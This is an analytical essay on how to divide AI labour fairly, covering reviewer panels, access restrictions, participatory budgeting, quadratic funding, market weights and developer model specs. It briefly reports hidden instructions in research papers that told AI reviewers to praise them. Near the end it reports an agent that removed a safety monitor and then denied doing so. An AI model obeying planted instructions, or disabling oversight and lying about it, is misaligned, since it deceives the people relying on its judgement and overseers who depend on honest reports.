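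### Whether AI reviewers would help

AI could make reviewing applications very cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, reading a 15,000-token application and writing a 2,000-token assessment would cost 20 cents, or about $13 for a whole DiRAC round. Long hidden reasoning might multiply that by ten, but the round would still cost less than a few hours of an expert's time. A decision could come the same day, and a researcher whose first experiment failed could apply again the next week.

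Bias would also be easier to test for. An operator could submit every application twice, once with a famous university's name and once with an obscure one, and see whether the score changed. Huber and colleagues needed hundreds of volunteers to run this kind of test on a single paper.

But applicants have AI as well, and they submit more applications when each one takes little effort, as the conference organisers found. They can also write text designed to sway an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could often recognise their own writing and tended to score it higher, which would favour applicants who used the same model as the panel. Repeating the assessment with the same model wouldn't remove such errors, because its copies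 mostly make the same mistakes. Human reviewers make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

Checking claims takes more AI labour than reading them, but it can be far more accurate. An AI reviewer could go through D's medical records and try to rule out ordinary explanations, instead of reading a single page from D. In the running example, a panel that never made a mistake could use up to 19 of the 120 agent-hours on such checks without doing worse than an equal ration. However, D would have to hand over the records, and some people would rather not apply than do that.

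An AI reviewer also can't settle what the panel should reward. People in the British study differed on whether fairness meant scientific merit, shares in proportion to funding, equal access, or service to national priorities. Someone has to choose among these before any reviewer, human or AI, can score an application.

### Danger and fair shares

Approval for Mythos is a safety measure, while a panel awards machine-hours because chips are scarce. With unlimited chips, nobody would need to divide AI labour, but there would still be good reason to keep criminals from using a model that can break into hospital computer systems. The safety restrictions could be lifted if every model were harmless, though a panel short of chips would still have to choose between A and D.

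A decision about safety often also settles who gets access. The June block on foreign users was a security measure, but it would have divided access to the best models by nationality if Anthropic had been able to apply it. Choosing Microsoft, Nvidia and Google for early access to Mythos made sense for safety, because so many people depend on their software, but it also gave three very rich companies a head start. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme through which security teams now apply is open only to paying customers. This rule is partly about safety, since billing details help to identify people, but it excludes anyone who can't afford a plan, regardless of how dangerous they are.

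This could harm D even if nobody decided that D deserves less. Fable's safeguards may send some questions about an unusual illness to a weaker model, and D can't apply for an exemption because D isn't a life-sciences organisation. An approved hospital or laboratory would have to take up the case. But although a strong claim to a diagnosis is a reason to get D one, it doesn't make it safe to give everyone in D's position an unrestricted biology model.

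Deciding who may use a dangerous ability, and for what, is easier to keep separate from deciding how many hours each person gets if the first decision is made before the second, under its own rule. Anthropic already does roughly this. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its three tiers of access for security teams, which then pay a price per token. But richer users can buy more tokens, so a large drug company can get far more use of Mythos than a small clinic with the same approval. Equal credits or a lottery among approved users would avoid that without making the model available to anyone new.

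The company selling AI labour also shouldn't be the only judge of which customers are too dangerous to serve. It has a reason to call small customers risky when it is short of chips and large ones safe when it is short of revenue. If an outside body set the criteria and heard appeals, a rejected clinic could at least find out whether it was turned down for poor security or for its small budget.

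## Democratic budgeting for shared projects

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a 2025 blog post, Altman imagined that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth. Without enough compute for both, he wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". He again proposes building more, eventually adding a gigawatt of capacity every week. At that rate, the second project could start ten weeks after the first. But Altman expects reaching that rate to take years, and by then people will have thought of other projects just as large.

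The earlier rules suit tutoring fairly well. An agent-hour spent teaching one student can't go to another, so a government could leave tutoring to the market, ration it or include it in a free tier. A cure is different, because every patient can benefit from the same research. A company could patent the cure and charge for it, but that would shut out patients who can't pay, even though treating them requires no further research. The research is therefore a public good, and individuals acting separately will put too little AI labour into it.

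### Why separate givers fall short

Suppose research into D's illness would also help B and C, and all three can give some of their own agent-hours to it. If the project already has *F* hours, one more hour for it is worth as much to each of them as 27/*F* hours for their own use.

| Hours in the project | Value of one more hour to each person | Value to all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 1 | 3 |
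| 54 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 81 | 0.33 | 1 |

Once the project has 27 hours, B would give up an hour to gain an hour's worth of benefit, so B stops giving, and so do C and D. Yet another hour would be worth three hours to the group. They would do best to continue to 81 hours, where one more hour is worth exactly what it costs. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson:

$$\sum_i V_i'(F) = 1$$

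Here *V<sub>i</sub>*′(*F*) is the value to person *i* of one more hour in the project. For private uses, only the value to the person who gets the hour would count.

If C gives all 27 hours, B and D benefit as much as C does and have no reason to add anything, which economists call free riding. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) shows that the shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit. If 3,000 people had the illness instead of three, they would still give only 27 hours in total when giving separately, but the best total would be 81,000.

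A government can prevent free riding by requiring everyone to contribute hours to projects approved by vote. But a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how much each person gains. Suppose a project costs 40 hours, 10 from each of the four people. If it is worth 50 hours to D and nothing to the others, it loses three to one, even though it is worth more than it costs. If it is worth 11 hours each to B, C and D and nothing to A, it passes three to one, even though it is worth only 33 hours in total.

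### Most votes first, or equal shares

Many cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of the public budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. Poland now has more than half of Europe's schemes and requires every major city to run one, according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025).

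Suppose the four people vote on how to spend all 120 agent-hours, and there are four proposals:

| Project | Cost in hours | Backers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 60 | B, C, D |
| P2 | 60 | B, C, D |
| P3 | 30 | A |
| P4 | 30 | B, C, D |

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. P1, P2 and P4 tie with three votes each. If larger projects go first in a tie, P1 and P2 use up the budget and A gets nothing. If smaller projects go first, the city funds P4 and P1, and A might then get P3 because P2 no longer fits. But A would have no protection if B, C and D proposed another 30-hour project of their own.

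Some cities protect minorities by giving each district its own budget. In *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) object that this does nothing for groups spread across a city, such as cyclists or parents. It would also do little for people with a rare disease, who may want the same AI research but seldom live near one another.

They propose a rule, now known as the method of equal shares, that finds such groups from the votes themselves. In the example it works like this:

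1. Each voter gets an equal share of the budget, 30 hours, to spend on projects they voted for.
2. A project's backers split its cost as evenly as they can. P4 would cost B, C and D 10 hours each, P1 or P2 would cost them 20 each, and P3 would cost A 30.
3. The project with the lowest payment per backer wins first. This is P4, which leaves B, C and D with 20 hours each.
4. P1 and P2 now tie. If P1 wins the tie, B, C and D spend their last 20 hours on it.
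5. Nobody can pay for P2 any more, but A still has 30 hours, which buy P3.

A quarter of the voters thus control a quarter of the budget. The *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes a variant that starts with the project that has the most votes and later counts a backer who can cover only half of an equal contribution as half a vote. This variant gives the same result here, however ties between P4 and the larger projects are broken.

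Peters and colleagues prove that the rule protects any group of voters that agrees on what it wants. Let *S* be a group among *N* voters, and let *T* be a set of projects that everyone in the group supports. If the group's share of the budget would pay for the whole set,

$$\text{cost}(T) \le \frac{|S|}{N} \times \text{budget},$$

then at least one member of the group gets at least as many projects they voted for as there are in *T*. A is a quarter of the voters and P3 costs a quarter of the budget, so A must get it. B, C and D can claim two projects, because P1 and P4 together cost 90 hours.

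The guarantee is weaker for groups whose members agree broadly but don't all support the same projects. Peters and colleagues found a rule that protects these groups too, but it takes too long to compute when there are many voters. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) looks for a faster way to get a similar guarantee when voters score projects.

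### Equal shares in Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka first used equal shares in April 2023, to spend a million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. The 6,586 voters chose 30 of 64 proposals. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) recounted the same ballots under the usual rule, which funds the projects with the most votes. That rule would have left 28 per cent of voters with nothing they had voted for, compared with 18 per cent under equal shares, and the south of the municipality without a project. The team includes the method's inventors, though anyone with the ballots can check the count, and people might have voted differently under another rule.

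About half of the voters chose only one project, which makes it hard for any rule to satisfy everyone. It also leaves money unspent, because many people's shares go to projects that can't win. The organisers therefore raised every voter's imaginary share from 151 złoty to 313, the most they could without the winners costing more than the real budget.

Aarau, in Switzerland, used equal shares the same year. According to Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, 1,703 people voted and 17 of the 33 projects won, whereas only 7 would have won under the usual rule. The third most popular project, a "Wild bees' paradise" supported by 34 per cent of voters, lost because it would have cost 40 per cent of the budget, more than its supporters' combined shares. People also proposed smaller projects than is usual elsewhere. Pournaras and colleagues,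 who helped to design the process, count this as an advantage because the money went further.

For AI research, this could be a serious drawback. Suppose B, C and D also want a 90-hour campaign, which would take all their hours. If each of them ticks both it and P4, the rule selects P4 first and leaves them too few hours for the campaign, even if they think it matters nine times as much. Letting them score projects solves this case. If they each give the campaign nine points and P4 one, the campaign takes 3.3 hours per point and P4 takes 10, so the rule selects the campaign first.

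Scores don't help with Altman's choice, where each project would take the entire budget. If 60 per cent of voters want only the cure and 40 per cent want only the tutoring, neither group can fund its project. Raising the shares, as Wieliczka did, would eventually let the larger group fund the cure, which is the same result as a majority vote. Equal shares would work better if researchers split both projects into stages, so that the majority could fund more of the cure and the minority some of the tutoring.

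### Quadratic funding

Instead of voting for projects, people can give up some of their own AI labour and have a common pool add to it. Buterin and colleagues propose that a project should receive

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s gift. If B, C and D give 9 hours each, the project gets (3 + 3 + 3)² = 81 hours, of which 27 come from them and 54 from the pool. If one person gives 27 hours, the project gets only those 27. The pool adds nothing for a single backer, because a project with one backer is no different from private use.

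In the illness example, 81 hours is also the best size for the project. At that point, each extra hour from B adds about three hours to the project, and each of those is worth a third of an hour to B. B therefore gains about one hour's worth of benefit for each hour given, and has no reason to give more or less. In general, people stop giving when

$$V_i'(F) = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

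and since the fractions on the right add up to one, the Samuelson condition holds. Nobody has to tell the operator what the project is worth to them.

The result depends on people knowing roughly what others will give, and on nobody minding how much is drawn from the pool. It also counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already made the distribution of resources fair. If people gave dollars, A would have far more influence than D. Having people give hours from equal rations would avoid this, though a law against giving hours away would need an exception for shared projects.

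Some projects are worth nothing until they are complete. For these, Buterin and colleagues suggest taking pledges for a limited time and collecting them only if the total is high enough. Someone can then pledge 9 hours of AI labour to a 60-hour project without worrying that it will stop at 40.

### Fake backers and loyal friends

If A gives 27 hours under three names, 9 from each, A's private project also gets 81 hours. When the pool is fixed, the extra hours come at other people's expense. For example, if the pool holds 54 hours and the operator scales every claim down to fit, A's project and the medical research are each due 54 hours from the pool but get 27. The research ends up with 54 hours in total instead of 81, while A's project gets 54 hours, twice what A gave. Quadratic funding therefore needs proof of personhood at least as much as a ration does.

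Buterin and colleagues also suggest paying only a fraction α of the full subsidy:

$$F = \alpha\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i c_i$$

With α at one tenth, the 27 hours A contributes under three names become 32.4 instead of 81. Buterin and colleagues say that fraud is then profitable only for someone with more than ten identities, but their calculation omits the second term of the formula, and including it gives even two identities a small profit. The lower subsidy also means that a project with many backers stops growing while another hour would still be worth about ten hours to its backers combined.

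Real people can collude as well. Suppose 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project and share what it receives. With α at one tenth, each gets back roughly $10,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing ends up about $800 ahead of one who pays, so a large ring may collapse unless its members can check on each other, which a shared app could easily do for them. Remedies include auditing small groups that receive large sums and letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, though people could also use that power to attack projects they merely dislike.

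Gitcoin, a platform, has used quadratic funding to support open-source software and other public goods. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed its funding rounds. Six said the formula rewarded the most popular projects too much. Donors had no time to read every description, so they gave to names they knew, and a project could gain more from marketing than from doing better work.

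Miller and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that people are selfish. If C gives to a project only because C likes D, the formula counts D's benefit twice, and the project gets more than it should. They proposed a version that counts agreement between groups instead of individuals:

| Who gives 9 hours each | Hours added by the pool |
| --- | --- |
| B, C and D, with no groups in common | 54 |
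| B and C from one group, D from another | 25.5 |
| B, C and D, all from the same group | 0 |

Between late 2023 and 2025, managers chose the new version, or a blend of the old and new, in 32 of 38 rounds, which together paid out about $4 million. All eight volunteers interviewed thought it distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a small gift no longer reliably attracted a large subsidy. The interviewers had designed the new version, and nobody measured whether the winning projects did more good.

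The change could harm medical research. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped together people who gave to the same projects. Patients with the same illness would look like a single group, although each would benefit from a cure. One of the volunteers had pointed out that people who independently reach the same conclusion "start getting penalized".

### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

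Brazil provides the best evidence on whether shared budgeting makes people better off. In the Porto Alegre model, residents attend open neighbourhood assemblies, list the projects they want and elect delegates, who draw up priorities for the whole city. A council of citizens and officials then ranks the projects by how many people each would help, how poor the area is and how badly it lacks the service. The mayor can still decline to carry out projects in the budget.

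*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) compares Brazilian municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting at different times between 1990 and 2004 with those that didn't. Adopters increased the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points more than the others, without spending more in total. Their infant mortality fell by an additional 1 to 2 deaths per 1,000 infants, or about 5 to 10 per cent of the 1990 level. Participatory budgeting plausibly caused both changes, because residents' meetings had regularly put sanitation near the top of their lists and dirty water is a major cause of infant deaths.

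Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, found the same pattern between 1989 and 2008 in 253 cities with at least 100,000 residents. The effect grew with time. In a summary for Good Authority, they reported that infant mortality fell by almost 20 per cent in cities that had used the model for more than eight years. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, which covered only 1991 to 2000, found no dramatic improvement in well-being.

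In both studies, mayors chose whether to adopt the model, so it wasn't assigned to cities at random. Many of the early adopters belonged to the Workers' Party, which had promised to move spending towards the poor. The results were also strongest under that party's mayors, so part of the effect may come from the mayors rather than the model. Both studies try to account for such differences but can't rule them out as an explanation. There is much less evidence from outside Brazil. *Participatory budgeting and well-being* (Touchton, McNulty and Wampler, 2024) found very few rigorous comparative studies with large samples.

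Besides voting, the Brazilian results depended on rules that directed extra money to poor areas and on residents knowing from daily life whether their street had a sewer. Voters can't judge as easily whether they need a research campaign into antibiotic resistance or whether it will work.

### Who votes, and what they know

Turnout is usually low. In June 2026, 3,393 people voted on how to spend €60,000 in Pori, Finland, according to the City of Pori's *Wading pools, flowers and illuminated bears*. That is about 4 per cent of residents. Turnout was roughly 8 per cent in Aarau and about 10 per cent in Wieliczka. People may not bother to vote when the budget comes to €18 per voter, and more might vote if a large part of their AI labour were at stake. But voters may still want different things from non-voters, and equal shares can represent only those who vote. Non-voters could get their shares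 back as private hours, which seems fair but would bring back free riding, since people could keep their hours and still benefit from the research.

An AI assistant could help with the reading that Gitcoin's donors had no time for. In Wieliczka, it could have gone through all 64 proposals and pointed out the ones that mattered to a particular resident. But if most voters used the same assistant, its maker could bias the result. Lovén (2026) warns in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that effective political participation may come to depend on which model a citizen can run. If A has a better model than D, A will have more influence even though their votes count equally.

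People can also share the work of judging proposals. Winterthur, another Swiss city, tried this in 2025 with a cultural fund. Participants cast individual votes, and small groups assessed the proposals against goals they had agreed on. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how the organisers turned the votes and assessments into spending power, then gave participants receipts that explained the result. For AI research, expert reviewers could check whether a project is feasible before anyone votes on it.

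Capture by insiders is harder to prevent. Critics of local participation, whom Gonçalves cites, fear that local elites will dominate the meetings and worsen inequality. But in Brazil, most participants and elected delegates had low incomes, according to research that Touchton and Wampler review. Lovén sees a similar risk in cooperatives that own compute publicly, because whoever designs the allocation rule takes over the power that investors had. Whoever decides which projects go on the ballot could also favour A over D, and a fair count of the votes wouldn't correct that.

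### How much to decide together

Collective decisions suit public goods, but there is little reason for people to vote on how one person uses an AI agent to fill in a form. In Brazil's participatory budgeting, residents usually decided on new public works, and most of the budget stayed outside the process. Touchton and Wampler report that the process covered between 10 and 100 per cent of capital spending, and up to about 15 per cent of the whole budget.

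To see what share of AI labour might be right for a shared project, suppose each of the four people has a ration of 30 hours and can contribute some of it. Each person gives the project a need weight of 0.5, which raises the total need weight from 8 to 10. If everyone contributes equally, the total score is highest when the project gets a fifth of the capacity, or 24 hours. If contributions are voluntary, A and B give 6 hours each and C and D give nothing, so the project gets only 12 hours.

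The four disagree about how large an equal contribution should be:

| Person | Private need weight | Preferred size of the project (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 24 |
| D | 4 | 13 |

All four get the same benefit from the project, but D has better uses for private hours than A does. In a vote between 13 hours and 24, D loses three to one. Sharing a large part of capacity equally can therefore hurt the people who need AI labour most, unless they contribute less than the others. If D's illness is the subject of the research, D may want a much larger project.

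Real public projects have no need weights, so nobody can calculate in advance what share of AI capacity they should get. A government could start with a few per cent and increase the share if the projects produced results. Research is a better candidate than tutoring, because the market already supplies some tutoring and would leave much of the research undone.

### Planning by need

A more ambitious proposal is to let AI plan the allocation of nearly everything. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note that critics of planned economies have long pointed to the difficulty of the calculations. They argue that artificial general intelligence might remove this obstacle and understand people's needs better than today's institutions do. Society could then provide universal services according to need instead of ability to pay. AI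 would work out the options, and citizens would discuss them and decide by direct vote. O'Neill and colleagues add that markets respond to wants, which advertising shapes, and that people don't always want what would be good for them.

In the running example, the calculation is already trivial once somebody knows the need weights, but finding them out is difficult. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945, saying that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it never reaches a planner. Buterin and colleagues make a related point about public goods. If a government already knew how much everyone would benefit from a project, its choice of method would hardly matter, so they looked for a method that works without that knowledge.

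AI could still collect far more of this knowledge than any past planning office. It could interview every citizen for an hour, notice needs people hadn't thought to mention, and update the plan daily. That might work well for services such as health care, where doctors already assess need and medical records can confirm much of what patients report.

An AI planner would work less well for the rest of what people want. People would have the same reason to exaggerate to it as to an expert panel. The planner could watch how people behave instead, but they would soon learn which behaviour gets them more hours. Some wants also don't exist until people see what is on offer and what they would have to give up for it. Prices, credits and quadratic funding all reveal how much people want something by making them give something up for it, so an AI planner would probably have to use something similar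 for most ordinary uses.

A vote on the planner's options wouldn't fully solve the problem, because citizens could choose only among the plans they saw. Lovén argues that AI is making competent-looking judgement easy to produce, while legitimacy, the authority that makes people accept a decision, remains scarce. Even if a plan were excellent, D might reasonably ask who chose the planner's goals. Voters would have a wider choice if several rival planners drafted options and citizens could add their own. Citizens would still have to tell the planners, honestly and in some detail, what they want.

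## Whose goals the AI labour serves under each rule

Citizens who gave an AI planner its goals would have to decide how much each person's wishes should count. Every other rule for dividing AI labour also weights people's wishes differently, usually without anyone choosing the weights. If an AI system is aligned with its principal, meaning that it reliably does what that person wants, each extra hour of its labour advances that person's goals and nobody else's.

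We can work out the weights from the hours. Multiply each person's part of the score by a further weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and look for the weights that would make a rule's division the best one possible. With *h<sub>i</sub>* for a person's hours and β<sub>i</sub> for their need weight, the answer is

$$\max_{h}\ \sum_i w_i\,\beta_i \ln h_i \ \text{ subject to } \sum_i h_i = 120 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i \propto \frac{h_i}{\beta_i}$$

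because the sum is highest when *w<sub>i</sub>*β<sub>i</sub>/*h<sub>i</sub>* is the same for everyone. In the market, A's 80 hours divided by a need weight of 1 give 80, and D's 20 hours divided by 4 give 5. The market therefore divides hours as if A's goals mattered 16 times as much as D's.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 free hours each, the rest for sale | 12 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
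| 30 tradable hours each | 9.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of all income pooled and shared | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal ration | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Twice as many credits for C and D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Queue | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Panel that confuses A with D | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal incomes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The market's weights match the four people's incomes, and the queue's weights match their spare time. When people must give up something they could use elsewhere to get AI labour, those with greater need give up a larger share of it, so the weights reflect only how much of it each person had to begin with.

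Although the ration gives everyone the same hours, it gives D's goals the least weight because D needs those hours more than the others do. Someone who rejects the need weights and thinks the four claims are equal would say that the ration gives everyone's goals the same weight.

### What a market maximises

Economists call these Negishi weights. Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what an extra dollar is worth to them. If doubling a person's income is worth the same to them whatever they earn, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to D, who has $50, as to A, who has $800. A's weight is therefore 16 times D's.

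Negishi used the weights to prove that an equilibrium exists. The procedure starts with equal weights and finds the division of all goods, including AI labour, that gives the largest sum. In the running example, each person then consumes $250 worth, so A has $550 left over and D has overspent by $200. The next step raises the weights of people with money left over and lowers those of people who have overspent. Negishi proved that some set of weights needs no further adjustment, and in this example it is 16 : 2 : 1 : 1.

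The theorem only describes what markets do, but economists sometimes use its weights in their policy advice. When climate policy models count everyone equally, their optimal policies tend to include large transfers from rich countries to poor ones, and modellers have used Negishi weights to prevent this. Stanton (2010) criticised the practice. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that a government should judge its other policies by counting everybody's welfare equally, even if redistribution between countries is impossible.

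The choice of weights also matters for AI labour. Suppose a government can't tax A but has 10 spare agent-hours to give away, and everyone already has their market hours. With Negishi weights, giving the spare hours to A adds 1.9 to the weighted sum and giving them to D adds 1.6, so A should get them. With equal weights, D should get them, because giving them to D adds 1.6 and giving them to A adds only 0.1.

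*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the market's weights as one dollar, one vote. It contrasts them with weights that count each person's smallest noticeable change equally, an idea it traces to the economist Francis Edgeworth. If D noticed each 5 per cent change in hours and A noticed only changes of 20 per cent, D's need weight would be nearly four times A's. This would give need weights some basis in measurement, but noticing a change isn't the same as needing it. An enthusiast who can tell two models apart at a glance may need the better one less than a sick person who can't.

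### When A's hours work against D

In a lawsuit, A's hours of AI labour can harm D even if D also has plenty. Suppose A and D are in court over $90, an hour of AI labour costs $1, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total hours used. If both can afford it, each does best to spend $22.50. Together they use 45 hours, and the odds are even, as they would be if each had used one hour. If the price halves, they still spend $22.50 each, so they use 90 hours and the odds don't change.

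D may not be able to afford $22.50 out of $50 a week. If D spends only $5, A's best reply is to spend about $16, and A then wins roughly three times out of four.

An equal ration evens the odds between A and D but doesn't stop them wasting hours on the case. Suppose each puts half of their hours into it. In the market, A uses 40 hours and D uses 10, so A wins 80 per cent of the time. Under the ration, both use 15, so each wins half the time. If only the hours left for other things count, the score falls by 3.5 under either rule, to 19.8 in the market and 23.7 under the ration.

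Some legal help is useful because a court should make fewer mistakes when both sides are well prepared. Frazier reports that people with legal representation in removal proceedings are 35 percentage points less likely to be removed, though some of that difference may arise because lawyers prefer strong cases. He also cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 per cent of the time. The first few hours of competent help probably benefit an unrepresented tenant a great deal, while the landlord's fiftieth hour mostly forces the tenant to respond. This favours guaranteeing help to both sides and limiting how much either can use.

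Politics has the same problem with more people involved. Sharp and colleagues warn that people with more and better agents could flood public consultations or run personalised propaganda campaigns. They also note that cheap agents could help grassroots groups draft proposals and organise. Many countries already limit what candidates may spend, but a limit set in money would need updating every year if AI labour kept getting cheaper, because the same budget would buy more campaigning.

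### What happened when agents haggled

Buyers and sellers both gain from a sale, but they compete over the price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much having the better agent matters. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted offers and haggled over more than 500 items on the company's messaging platform, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

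Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the runs differed. They actually exchanged the goods in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

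| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth 12 or 13 per cent of that price to either the buyer or the seller. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

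The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be chance.

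Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either. Anthropic notes that this seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions affected how well their agents performed. But it also notes that another 2025 study, by Zhu and colleagues, also found that larger models negotiate better.

Anthropic's participants were volunteers from one company, trading things such as ping-pong balls with colleagues. The price estimates also cover only deals that the agents completed, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. But a firm that haggles with thousands of customers has much more reason to exploit them than these agents had to exploit each other. If people can't tell that they are losing, they have no reason to pay for a better agent, so competition between AI companies won't fix the problem. In the running example, D's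 low spending on quality could reflect ignorance as easily as low need.

An agent can also fail its principal without any opponent, and more hours of AI labour don't help much if the agent is working towards the wrong thing. One employee's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned. Claude had evidently learned a lot about his taste from a ten-minute conversation, but not that he already had that snowboard.

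Sharp and colleagues call disparities of this kind agentic inequality. They ask whether agents call for a stricter standard than societies apply to rich people hiring better lawyers, because agents can work at any scale without supervision. The lawsuit example suggests that they do for positional uses, because a rich litigant today eventually runs out of good lawyers and of time to instruct them, and both limits are looser for agents.

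*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that others have proposed: a guaranteed baseline of service, and credentials that let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials might work in a market for second-hand bikes, although D would lose the chance to trade with people who have better agents. They wouldn't help against a landlord or an insurer, because D can't limit disputes to people whose agents are equally weak. The paper also points out that agents could reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users.

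### Limits and defaults from the developer

Whichever rule divides the hours of AI labour, the company that trains the model decides what people can do with them. OpenAI publishes its decisions in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

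The order of authority matters most for people who use AI inside someone else's product. If D's landlord offers tenants a free chatbot, the landlord's instructions rank above D's. D may get plenty of AI labour this way, but the landlord directs part of it. OpenAI's boundaries limit what the landlord can demand, which is a good reason for having them.

Within its boundaries, OpenAI wants the model to support the user's goals without taking decisions away from them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If D is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that D could regret it, but should leave the decision to D. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most of the rules are defaults that users and businesses can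 change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Defaults are still powerful because few people change them. Suppose a model's defaults quietly steered 5 per cent of everyone's AI labour towards its maker's interests, for example by favouring products from the maker's partners. That would be 6 of the 120 hours, more than half of what C can buy in the market. No allocation rule would reduce this share, since the same defaults would apply to everybody under both equal rations and equal incomes.

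Firm limits protect people whom the user might harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life, and Mowshowitz finds these red lines unchanged in the new version. They cover the worst positional uses but not ordinary ones, such as a long lawsuit. Users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which slightly weakens the position of outsiders, though it may make little difference in practice.

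OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against an AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". But the company alone writes the rules at the top of the hierarchy. It asked the public for objections in October, but the public has no vote on the rules. For now, people's best protection is to switch to a company with different rules, which works only if they can afford the alternative and know how the rules differ.

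All of this assumes that models follow the rules. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent had recently removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. When an agent behaves like that, its labour serves neither the user nor the company.

### If the state supplies the model

A government that provides AI to everyone, as South Korea plans to do through three groups of companies, gains some of the developer's power over the AI's limits and defaults. This has advantages, because voters can replace a government and constitutional rights usually bind states more tightly than companies. In the United States, the First Amendment would give D grounds to sue over a public assistant that refused to help criticise the president, but a private company can generally choose what its assistant refuses to do.

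The state also has conflicts of interest that a chip-maker or a software company doesn't. D may want help appealing against a tax bill or organising a protest, and the state would then be supplying help against itself. Many countries handle a similar conflict through legal aid, where the state pays independent lawyers to argue against it. The equivalent for AI would be for the government to pay for the model but have no access to its instructions or to the records of what people ask.

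Frazier proposes that the government buy tokens in bulk and let people spend their allocation with any certified provider, much as they choose a bank. Officials could still refuse to certify a model they disliked, so an independent body should probably handle certification. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on one provider, even a public one, could lock people in. They add that people with fewer alternatives depend more on their agents and so suffer more when the service gets worse.

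Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the supplier's control. But Lovén argues that they aren't enough alone, because whoever owns the chips then controls access. If public chips run only closed models, control stays with whoever manages the public system. He concludes that a half-finished reform can be worse than none, since powerful actors adapt to the part that exists. That seems too strong in D's case, since D would gain from almost any access, but a government that wants D to be independent of the government would need to provide both open models and public chips.

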